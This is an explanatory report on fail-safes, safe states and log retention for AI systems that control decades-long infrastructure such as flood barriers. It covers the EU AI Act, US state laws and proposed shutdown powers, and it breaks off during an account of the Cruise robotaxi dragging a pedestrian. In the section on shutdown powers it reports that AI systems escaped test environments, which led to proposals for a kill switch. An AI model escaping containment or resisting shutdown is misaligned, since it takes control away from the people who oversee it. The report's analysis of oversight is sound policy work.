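# Fail-Safes and Traceable Records in AI Systems Built to Run for Decades

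## What fail-safes and traceability mean, and what a life of decades changes

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems control or advise equipment that owners expect to keep for 20 to 80 years, such as flood barriers, railways, power plants and medical implants. The AI will sometimes go wrong in that time. A *fail-safe* is a design feature that limits harm when a system, or the feature itself, fails. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did, which version did it, what inputs it had and under whose authority it acted. Engineers worked on both long before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from trains, aircraft and chemical plants.

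A train's air brake is a familiar fail-safe. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and air from a local reservoir puts the brakes on, even if the driver has noticed nothing.

A system's *safe state* is the condition it should enter when it can no longer be trusted to operate normally. At a road junction, this is a flashing signal in all directions. Traffic-light controllers typically include a separate unit that detects faults, such as two conflicting greens, and switches the junction to flashing. That unit is a *protection channel*. When an AI is in charge, the protection channel is equipment separate from the AI that detects danger and puts the system in its safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state because it cannot simply stop. It has several engines with separate fuel feeds so that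 it can keep flying if one engine fails. This makes it *fail-operational*, meaning that it can keep performing its essential function after a failure when stopping would be dangerous.

A *demand* is an occasion that calls for the fail-safe to act. For a fire door that swings shut when a metal link melts, a fire is a demand. The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the fail-safe does not work when a demand occurs. A door with a PFD of 1 in 1,000 would stay open in about one fire out of a thousand. A *false trip* occurs when the fail-safe acts without a demand, as when the door shuts and there is no fire. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), contrasts protection that acts on demand, such as anti-lock brakes, with continuous control, such as the fly-by-wire systems that move an aircraft's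 control surfaces. A dangerous failure in continuous control leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. An AI that runs a plant all day is a continuous controller, and its protection channel is what intervenes if it fails dangerously.

### Traceability, transparency and explanation

*Transparency* is the disclosure of information about a system to those entitled to it, such as operators, regulators or the public. A system can have transparency or traceability without the other. A power company may keep a complete *log*, an automatic, time-ordered record of events, and show it only to an accident investigator. Another may publish a readable yearly summary of what its AI did, without enough detail to reconstruct any single decision. An explanation differs from both because it is an account of why a system produced a given output. It may be clear and persuasive but wrong, and no one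 can check it without a record of the inputs and the system version.

Two Dutch storm barriers are an example: the Maeslant, a pair of huge floating gates that close off the waterway to Rotterdam, and the smaller Hartel nearby. In 2023 the government's review body for IT projects examined a plan to replace some of their control systems. Its letter, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), is public and blunt, so transparency was good. But according to a footnote, the reviewers could be given only a small part of the log files. They called this a risk because analysts need the logs to work out how reliable the barriers are.

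Records therefore matter to the fail-safe as well as to accident investigators. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers may have to treat logging as a critical function, because investigators will need the logs after a failure. Their example is Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, whose failures were difficult to demonstrate conclusively.

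### A hypothetical flood barrier

A hypothetical barrier crosses a river near the sea. An AI reads the forecasts and water gauges and sets the gates, and the owner expects it to do so for 40 years. A much simpler protection channel can take control of the gates. About once a year, the water rises high enough to endanger the town behind the barrier if the gates stay open. The barrier is more like the aircraft than the train, because gates that stop halfway through closing would not protect the town.

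Each of these high waters counts as a demand on the protection channel, as if the AI were certain to fail. This pessimistic assumption follows what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "pure" dependability perspective, in which the safety argument does not rely on the AI behaving well. The hypothetical channel has a target PFD of 1 in 1,000 and would face about 40 demands over 40 years. If the PFD never changed and the demands were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4%. With a PFD of 1 in 100 it would be about 33%, and with 1 in 10 a failure would be almost certain.

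The builders of the real Maeslant barrier had the same target. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, reports that the designers chose a completely automatic closure to reach 1 in 1,000, because it was meant to rule out human error. The barrier opened in 1997, but a new analysis in 2003 put the failure probability at about 1 in 10, for two main reasons. The designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software tasks together, while the later analysts estimated one for each task, and even the lowest of these exceeded the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, had not set up.

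Rijkswaterstaat concluded that 1 in 1,000 could not be achieved and settled for 1 in 100 after a study found that the looser requirement would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike. To meet the new figure, it formally allowed for people to repair or work around failures during a closure, although the designers had kept people out. Mooyaart reports that the periodic assessments were still often worse than 1 in 100. In October 2026 a Rijkswaterstaat adviser said in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026) that two of the country's six storm surge barriers had failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025. The hypothetical target is therefore ambitious, and a builder who promised it would need strong evidence.

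The hypothetical barrier, with one demand a year, is also right at the limit of "low demand" mode. According to the IEC wording in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, a protection system is in this mode if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the *proof test*, a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults. The hypothetical channel therefore qualifies if its staff test it at least every two years. Outside low demand mode, the measure changes from PFD to dangerous failures per hour. A rising sea could push the barrier over the yearly limit, since higher water means more closures.

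### What forty years change

In *How will we build the tools to maintain the software*, Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, answered the website Edge's request for "the last question" by asking about software "in long-lived online devices that can kill us". Age also affects equipment other than software, even when that equipment sits idle.

If each high water lasts half a day, the hypothetical protection channel works for 20 days in 40 years and can fail while it waits the rest of the time. Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues (2023), in *Economic optimization of coastal flood defence systems*, note that a barrier's electrical and mechanical parts often become unavailable at rest, either because they are under repair or because of *dormant failures*, faults that stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them, such as a seized valve that nobody has tried to open.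 Staff at the Maeslant and Hartel barriers run tests every month and a full closure every year. How much this helps depends on *test coverage*, the share of dangerous dormant failures that a proof test can reveal. Spare parts help less than their number suggests if one cause can disable them all, a *common-cause failure*. Mooyaart singles out the Maeslant barrier's ballast system for closer study of such failures because it contains many identical components.

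Control hardware wears out much sooner than gates do. Rijkswaterstaat replaced the computers of the Hartel barrier and of the Maeslant gate drive in 2011, and by 2023 it expected them to reach the end of their technical life within a few years. The Maeslant barrier's main control system reaches the end of its technical life in 2030, and Rijkswaterstaat asks for a successor that lasts at least 15 years in its *Marktconsultatie inzake project Vervangen Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Maeslantkering (BESW)* (2025). At that pace, the hypothetical barrier would go through about three generations of control computers.

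New software can also be hard to prove reliable. Rijkswaterstaat renovated the Maeslant barrier's control system between 2009 and 2012, but in 2014 no one could sufficiently demonstrate its reliability, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2019). A redesign began in 2016, ran late, and started again in 2019 with a deadline before the storm season of 2021/22. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), there was still no new system in October 2025, after several kinds of contract had failed. The barrier closed successfully in a storm on 3 January 2018 and in its yearly trial closures up to the date of the minister's letter, but Rijkswaterstaat lacked evidence that it would close 99 times in 100.

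For the Hartel controls and the Maeslant gate drive, the 2023 reviewers recommended keeping the old software and moving it to new hardware. They had found about 2,100 incidents at the barriers over twelve years and could trace none of them to errors in that software. The government stopped the tender for new software, as the Dutch trade publication Computable reported. The finding rests partly on the incomplete logs, which weakens it a little. Still, the old code had a long record that any replacement would have lacked. The lack of a record matters more for an AI, because a retrained model is in effect new software, and an owner may want one every few years.

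Keeping old software creates its own problems. Anderson (2018), in *Making Security Sustainable*, wrote that even five-year-old software is hard to patch, because the tools that turn its source code into a running program usually won't work on a modern platform. A newer compiler may also delete instructions that a programmer added to protect secret keys, because they don't affect the program's output. Yet Light Blue Touchpaper's *When safety and security become one* (2017) predicted that durable goods such as vehicles would need patches for thirty or forty years.

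Cryptography weakens too. Digital signatures can make a log *tamper-evident*, so readers can detect later changes even if nothing prevented them. The signatures depend on calculations that are too hard for attackers today, but nobody can guarantee that they will still be too hard in 2066. Old records may also need old software. *Replay* means running a preserved model again on recorded inputs to check or study a past decision. It requires a machine that can still run the model.

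The people and firms behind a system also change over decades. In SE Radio's interview *Ross Anderson on Software Obsolescence* (2023), Anderson described appliances that stop working because the manufacturer no longer maintains a server. The Maeslant barrier's decision software came from the firm CMG, which had become Logica by the time of Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011). Rijkswaterstaat gave Logica the maintenance work without a tender because no other firm could supply the necessary knowledge at short notice. For the gate drive, the 2023 reviewers counted 77 questions about how the system worked that the documents from 2011 could not answer. The answers were in the source code, but after more than a year it was still unclear which parts of that code Rijkswaterstaat was allowed to give to a new supplier.

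The standards used to judge a system also change over decades. The IEC published the definitions volume of its main safety standard, IEC 61508, in December 1998 and withdrew that edition in April 2010 (IEC, 1998). A further revision was in draft by 2025 (IEC, 2025). The right target may change too. Mooyaart calculates that about 25 centimetres of sea-level rise could make the economically best requirement for the Maeslant barrier ten times stricter, returning it to roughly the 1 in 1,000 that its builders failed to reach.

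### Evidence from older systems

No modern AI system has run for decades. Engineers have learned about long service from older protection systems and recorders, and the Maeslant barrier is one of the closer parallels. Its decision software has ordered closures without human help since 1997, based on predicted water levels and wind, which it recalculates every ten minutes. Beers et al. (2025) describe this software as the overarching part of the control system, with a separate part below it for the machinery. If an AI replaced the decision software, the system would look much like the hypothetical barrier.

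Much of the older evidence still applies. A pump or a relay ages in the same way whether an AI or a conventional program switches it on, and experts retire from both kinds of project. Engineers can use the service record of earlier protection channels to assess a new one of conventional design. However, Mooyaart warns that present risk analyses of storm barriers rely on data from other industries, such as nuclear power and offshore work, which may not apply to barriers.

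Beers et al. set out to build a formal model of the Maeslant control software, precise enough for a computer to check whether the software has the properties it should. Classical safety work depends on this kind of understanding, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge a near-complete understanding of AI based on machine learning to be infeasible. This limits how much confidence a good record can support. If a system has run for some period without failure and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run as long again are about even. If engineers already have strong reasons to think the design is free of dangerous faults, the same record can support confidence in a period ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this applies to AI components. If they are right, ten years without failure from the hypothetical barrier's AI would give only about even odds for the next ten, and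 it is hard to see why even those odds should apply to a retrained model.

Older systems have also had people who could run them by hand. The Rijkswaterstaat adviser told EenVandaag that the software was the greatest risk, but that staff could always switch it off and close the barrier themselves. Staff closed the Maeslant barrier manually in 2016 as a planned exercise. If an AI had run the hypothetical barrier's gates for thirty years, its staff's ability to do the same would depend on how often they had practised.

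## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the most detailed legal rules on how long an AI's logs must be kept and whether people must be able to stop the system. Most of the Act's safety duties concern systems that it classes as *high-risk*, and they fall on two parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. At the hypothetical barrier, the provider would be the firm that supplies the AI, and the deployer would be the public agency that owns the gates. An agency that developed its own AI would be both.

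### When the EU duties start, and for what equipment

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, so late standards will not delay the duties unless legislators change the law again.

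The date depends on the kind of long-lived equipment. The 2027 date applies to an AI that protects a power grid, because Annex III includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI in a heart implant has until the 2028 date, because implants are medical devices, which come under Section A of Annex I. Railways and aircraft are in Section B, where the Act's technical requirements take effect only through each sector's own rules.

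Neither annex names flood defences, and "supply of water" poorly describes a barrier that keeps water out. The hypothetical barrier might instead come under the Act as machinery, since motors move its gates, but the July 2026 law moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight, log retention and monitoring, among others. A barrier owner therefore cannot yet read the exact rules that may apply to the gates.

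The amended definition of a *safety component* covers both components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure endangers either. The hypothetical barrier's AI fits both groups. The law's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation from the first group. But a power-plant controller whose failure could injure people would still fit the second, even if its supplier described it as an efficiency tool.

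If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, the supplier may keep selling identical units. A private power company could therefore install an AI in November 2027, leave its design alone and run it until 2067 without the high-risk duties ever applying. This gives owners a legal reason to freeze a design, whether or not that is good engineering. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, with or without a design change. The hypothetical agency would have to meet that deadline even if it bought its AI before the relevant date.

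### What the EU Act requires of a working system

If the Act applies in full to the hypothetical barrier, Article 12 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*) requires the system to be capable of "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and supervise its daily operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so the provider of a flood barrier has to work out which events are relevant.

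Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that describe what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. The instructions must also state the system's expected lifetime, the hardware it needs and the maintenance it requires, including software updates. These details may be the most useful part for equipment meant to last 40 years. If the AI's expected lifetime is eight years, an agency knows when it buys the system that it will need several successors. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

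Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording suits a train or a factory robot better than a barrier that has to be fail-operational. The hypothetical provider could sensibly read it as a duty to stop the AI while the gates keep moving under other control. Article 14 does not require the system to stop automatically when no one is watching, and it sets no time limit for stopping.

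A separate protection channel is not compulsory either. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels, but the Act does not set a minimum. An AI whose fail-safe has a PFD of 1 in 10 would not breach any numerical limit in the Act, although an authority could argue that this is inappropriate for a barrier that protects a town.

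Once the system is in service, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but under the July 2026 law it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The preamble presents this change as flexibility for providers, but it may also make their monitoring harder to compare. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it dangerous, to suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The hypothetical agency can safely suspend the AI only if something else can close the gates.

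### What could lawfully be gone in year 15

An AI system must record events throughout its life, but the records may only have to be kept for a much shorter time. Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to keep the logs under its control for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period.

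The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* reproduces the requirement that a provider keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality management records, the decisions of any outside body that assessed the system, the changes that body approved, and the formal declaration that the system complies. Each member state must also decide how these documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes within the ten years.

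Suppose the hypothetical barrier's AI goes on the market and into service in January 2030, and the gates close too late in January 2045. The provider's duty to keep the documentation would have ended in January 2040, so the provider may have destroyed the design description, the account of the training data and the test results five years before the accident. The barrier would still have 25 years of its planned life left.

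If both parties kept the logs only for the minimum period, those from before July 2044 would be gone, which is 14 and a half of the 15 years. If the last dangerous high water before the accident came in February 2044, its log could have disappeared in August. Investigators might then have the log of the failed closure and several months of calm weather, but no earlier closure under real conditions to compare it with, so they could not tell whether the gates had been closing a little later every year.

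The trained model itself might also be missing, because it is not among the documents Article 18 requires a provider to keep. A provider that retrained the model in 2033 could delete the old version soon afterwards without breaching that article, though it would still have to keep the old version's paperwork. Nobody could then replay a decision the old version made in 2032.

How much of this would be lawful depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. Six months is only the minimum, and an authority could argue with good reason that no period shorter than several storm seasons is appropriate for equipment that is needed so rarely. The hypothetical agency could not be sure that this argument would succeed, because the Act does not set a longer period and no authority has yet enforced these duties. It would be safer to write a retention period of 40 years or more into the purchase contract.

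Laws for particular sectors set other retention periods. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires software-based safety systems to keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year, and requires a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of implants to keep their documentation for at least 15 years after the last device goes on the market. In the United States, the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.71 requires power plants, whose equipment lasts for decades, to keep their required records until their licence ends if no other period applies.

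### Draft standards and what they oblige anyone to do

Standards are supposed to turn general duties, worded with terms such as "appropriate", into instructions an engineer can follow. The main European candidate for AI logs is prEN 18229-1. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) put it out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its expected publication date is 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the first of the EU dates.

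CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* would help with the problem of year 15. It requires the provider to consider whether the harm from each dangerous situation would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and establish its cause. Deaths in a flood are clearly irreversible. A flood is obvious within hours, but an inquiry into its cause may take years, so keeping logs for six months would rarely be enough. However, the criterion does not require keeping them for the whole life of the barrier.

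In connection with Article 12, the draft also defines traceability narrowly, as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is less than reconstructing a decision in full. The hypothetical barrier could pass that check and still have closed too late. An investigator would then also want to know which forecasts the AI had received and who had authorised its settings.

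A companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI logging. National standards bodies voted on the draft from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, and the European version is expected on 14 June 2027. According to the introduction of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the relevance of events can change later. This is a strong reason to review the logging of a 40-year system from time to time. Logging also costs money and can slow the AI down, according to the same introduction. CEN's draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and two other unpublished standards, so a delay to any of them could also delay CEN's draft.

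ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the standard most relevant to fail-safes. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The standard follows an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes possible architectures. Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and is further from publication than the drafts on logging.

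A draft standard is voluntary, although a buyer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. CEN's draft carries a warning that it "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". Finished standards are usually voluntary too, but they gain legal value in the EU when the Commission cites them in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following CEN's draft does not give a provider that presumption. A provider that does not follow the draft must still comply with Article 12 once the duty applies, and must show in some other way that it complies.

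None of these logging drafts fills the gap on reliability, so an engineer would turn to the older IEC 61508, which sorts protection functions into four *safety integrity levels*. In low demand mode, level 2 covers an average PFD from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, and level 3 covers 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000. The hypothetical barrier's target of 1 in 1,000 is the boundary between the two. A law can also set a figure for one kind of equipment, as the Dutch requirements for storm surge barriers do. Such a rule applies whether an AI or a conventional program moves the gates, and it gives the hypothetical agency a firmer target than the AI Act does.

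### The United States: laws in force and laws on their way

American AI safety laws mostly concern the companies that develop the largest general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The larger ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. A company that removes confidential passages from the documents it publishes must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism or operating logs for equipment.

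An AI that reads water gauges and sets gates would probably need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so *California SB 53* (2025) would not apply to its developer. In the law's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. If the hypothetical provider built its system on a large company's model, SB 53 would apply to that company, but the company's duties would concern the model in general and not the barrier.

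New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could find that a company does not follow its own safety plan, but they would have no reason to open a barrier's gates and test its protection channel.

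Montana has the American law closest to the hypothetical case. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but one section covers AI that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill as introduced would also have required deployers to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but the enacted text contains only the policy requirement. A deployer might well include a fail-safe in its policy, but the act does not require one, and it allows the deployer to write the policy after the AI is in service.

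### Who may order a shutdown

The laws above leave the decision to stop an AI mainly to the companies that make or use it. The EU Act is a partial exception. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. This process is too slow to help during a storm, when the gates must close within hours.

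In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to implement shutdown capabilities before training a model, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom revived the idea in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems broke out of test environments. He ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

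The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November 2026. Companies would have to develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment, and the state could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. These are proposals, but two related bills have already become law, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. Neither gives the state power to shut a model down.

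The argument for the new power is that companies may fail to restrain themselves when it matters most. A company that switches off its main product loses revenue and customers, so its managers may persuade themselves that the danger is smaller than it is. The governor's office points to dozens of recent escapes from test environments and warns that, without authority to act, people could lose sight of how the technology develops and lose control over it. Verification also matters because an official's shutdown order is of little use if the company has never tested a shutdown and may be unable to carry one out.

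Members of Congress are considering similar powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes the outline of a SAFE AI Act, released on 19 November 2026. The Act would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would penalise near misses and require broader incident reports. Congress had enacted neither when the article appeared on 23 November. The article notes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would establish either.

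Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, had raised this kind of objection a month earlier on the legal website Lawfare. They call it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The California summary answers only part of this. It gives the decision to "the state" without naming an official and does not define an emergency. Supporters could reply that later legislation can name the official and that emergencies are hard to define in advance. That is a fair answer on who decides and, to some extent, on when, but it does not help much with what an order would switch off, which matters most for infrastructure.

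Suppose the hypothetical barrier's AI runs on a large company's model that a hundred other plants also use, and the state orders the model shut off because it has been attacking computers elsewhere. The order may be entirely justified, but if it comes as the water rises, the barrier loses its controller at the worst moment, and every other plant using the model loses its controller too. A protection channel that relied on the same model would also stop, so the safety measure would cause a common-cause failure. The barrier would be safe if its simpler channel could handle every high water alone, but owners who had counted on the AI being available most of the time would be at greater risk.

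Aviation has a precedent for a better-drafted order. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. A shutdown law could similarly exempt systems that are performing an essential function, or require enough notice for a plant to hand over to its backup. An exemption also carries a risk, because a dangerous model could keep running exactly where it could do the most damage. Klaassen and Frazier's objection is therefore a strong reason to specify the power carefully before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason to have no such power, since a company that shut down its own model in a hurry would cause the same problem for the barrier.

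The table separates what applied on 5 December 2026 from what did not.

| Duty | Who bears it | Duration | Reliability figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (EU AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | Lifetime of the system | None | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Inform deployers (Article 13) | Provider | No fixed period | No minimum; provider declares accuracy | Same dates |
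| Allow people to intervene or stop (Article 14) | Provider builds it in; deployer assigns the people | While in use | None | Same dates |
| Keep documentation (Article 18) | Provider | 10 years from market or service | None | Same dates |
| Keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | Appropriate period, at least 6 months | None | Same dates |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Lifetime of the system | None | Enacted; in practice follows the same dates |
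| Report critical incidents (California SB 53) | Frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | In force |
| Adopt a risk management policy (Montana) | Deployer of AI controlling critical infrastructure | No fixed period | None | In force |
| Publish a framework and report incidents (New York RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | Reports within 72 hours | None | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
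| Undergo independent audits (Illinois SB 315) | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | None | Enacted; not yet in force |
| Keep logs until harm can be identified and attributed (prEN 18229-1) | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Depends on the harm | None | Draft |
| Verify shutdown protocols and obey state shutdown orders (California) | AI companies | Not specified in the summary | None in the summary | Proposal |

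## Choosing the safe state and the conditions for entering it

Under the EU AI Act, people should be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but the provider has to determine what that state is. A designer can do this by listing the hazards and the states the equipment could enter, checking each state against each hazard, and ranking the acceptable states so that the system has a fallback if it cannot reach the best one.

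Most equipment has much the same options for a safe state. It can stop, hold its present position, slow down, or pass control to a person or a simpler controller. If it passes control, the design must also specify what the equipment does until the handover. For example, if an engineer needs forty minutes to reach a barrier, the design must specify whether the gates are open, closed or partly open during that time.

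The list of hazards deserves the most care, because nobody designs protection against a hazard that is missing from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes how BMW developed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, uses potholes as an example. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, engineers consider potholes only if the product's definition requires the car to cope with them. Without that requirement, even engineers who follow the standard carefully derive no safety measure for potholes. At the hypothetical barrier, an analyst who listed only storm surges would conclude that closed gates are always safe.

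### Open, held and closed gates

The table checks three gate positions at the hypothetical barrier against five conditions.

| Condition | Gates open | Gates held partway | Gates closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm sea, ordinary river | Safe | Obstructs ships | Stops ships; river slowly rises behind the gates |
| Storm surge, ordinary river | Sea floods the town | Sea floods the town more slowly; currents strain the gates | Safe for most of a day |
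| Calm sea, river in flood | Safe, because the river drains | River drains too slowly | River floods the town within hours |
| Storm surge, river in flood | Sea floods the town | Water may enter from both sides | Safe for a few hours |
| Ship in the opening | Safe if the sea is calm | Ship may get clear | Gates hit the ship |

No gate position is safe in every condition. Even in a surge, closed gates are safe only for a time, because the river keeps flowing in behind them. Suppose the river water spreads over 50 square kilometres and can rise 1.5 metres before it reaches the streets. An ordinary river flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second raises it by about 7 centimetres an hour, so the gates can stay shut for about 21 hours. A flood of 5,000 cubic metres per second raises it by 36 centimetres an hour, so they can stay shut for only about four hours. If the surge lasts half a day during such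 a flood, the gates will have to open before it ends, when the ebb tide takes the sea below the river, and then close again.

The safe state therefore depends on the river and the tide. The protection channel needs water levels from both sides of the gates and enough power to move them more than once. A fail-safe as simple as a train's air brake would not work here, because gates that dropped whenever the power failed would protect the town from a surge but could flood it when the river was high.

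The real Maeslant barrier also depends on working equipment. According to a caption in 360Cities' *Maeslant Barrier Netherlands*, its hollow gates float out of their docks, swing into the waterway and sink to the bottom when they fill with water. Pumps have to empty the gates to reopen the waterway. If the equipment broke down after the gates had floated out but before they had sunk, the waterway would be neither open nor closed.

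### Putting the fallbacks in order

People and computers have opposite roles in closing two Dutch barriers. The Maeslant barrier closes automatically when the forecast for Rotterdam exceeds three metres above the Dutch reference level (roughly mean sea level), and Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier* describes a team on hand to intervene. At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, people normally start the closure. A forecast of 2.75 metres brings the team to the site, and Rijkswaterstaat's *Precision work on the Eastern Scheldt Barrier* (2025) puts the usual warning time at 16 to 24 hours. If nobody can be there to decide, a computer starts to close the gates once the water actually reaches 3.00 metres, according to Neeltje Jans, the visitor park beside the barrier.

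The emergency computer is a good last resort because it can work without a forecast, but it starts late. Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier* gives a closing time of about 75 minutes. If the hypothetical barrier's gates took that long and the sea rose by 40 centimetres an hour, the water would be half a metre higher by the time they shut. The builders would have to set the emergency trigger lower to allow for this, and accept some unnecessary closures.

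A sequence for the hypothetical barrier could combine both orders:

1. If the AI's inputs look unusual, it keeps control, but the protection channel blocks any gate movement outside fixed limits. Staff set out for the barrier.
2. If the doubt grows or the AI stops responding, the protection channel takes over and follows the national water-level forecast.
3. If the forecast stops arriving, the channel uses its own gauges. It closes the gates when the sea reaches a set level and is higher than the river, and opens them when the sea falls below the river.
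4. If the gauges fail, staff read the levels themselves and operate the gates by hand.
5. If the gates will not move, staff warn the town.

Each automatic step needs less equipment than the one before, so a single failure is less likely to defeat several of them. Staff set out at step 1 because they may be needed hours later, when the roads are flooded. The list leaves out slowing the gates down because closing them slowly in a rising sea is almost as bad as not closing them. The channel that carries out these steps must not depend on the AI it replaces.

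### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a fallback sequence of this kind. A car could finish its trip after a minor malfunction, would pull over after a more serious one, and would stop quickly in its lane if it lost its main driving system altogether. Separate software determined what the car did after a collision.

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked, hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

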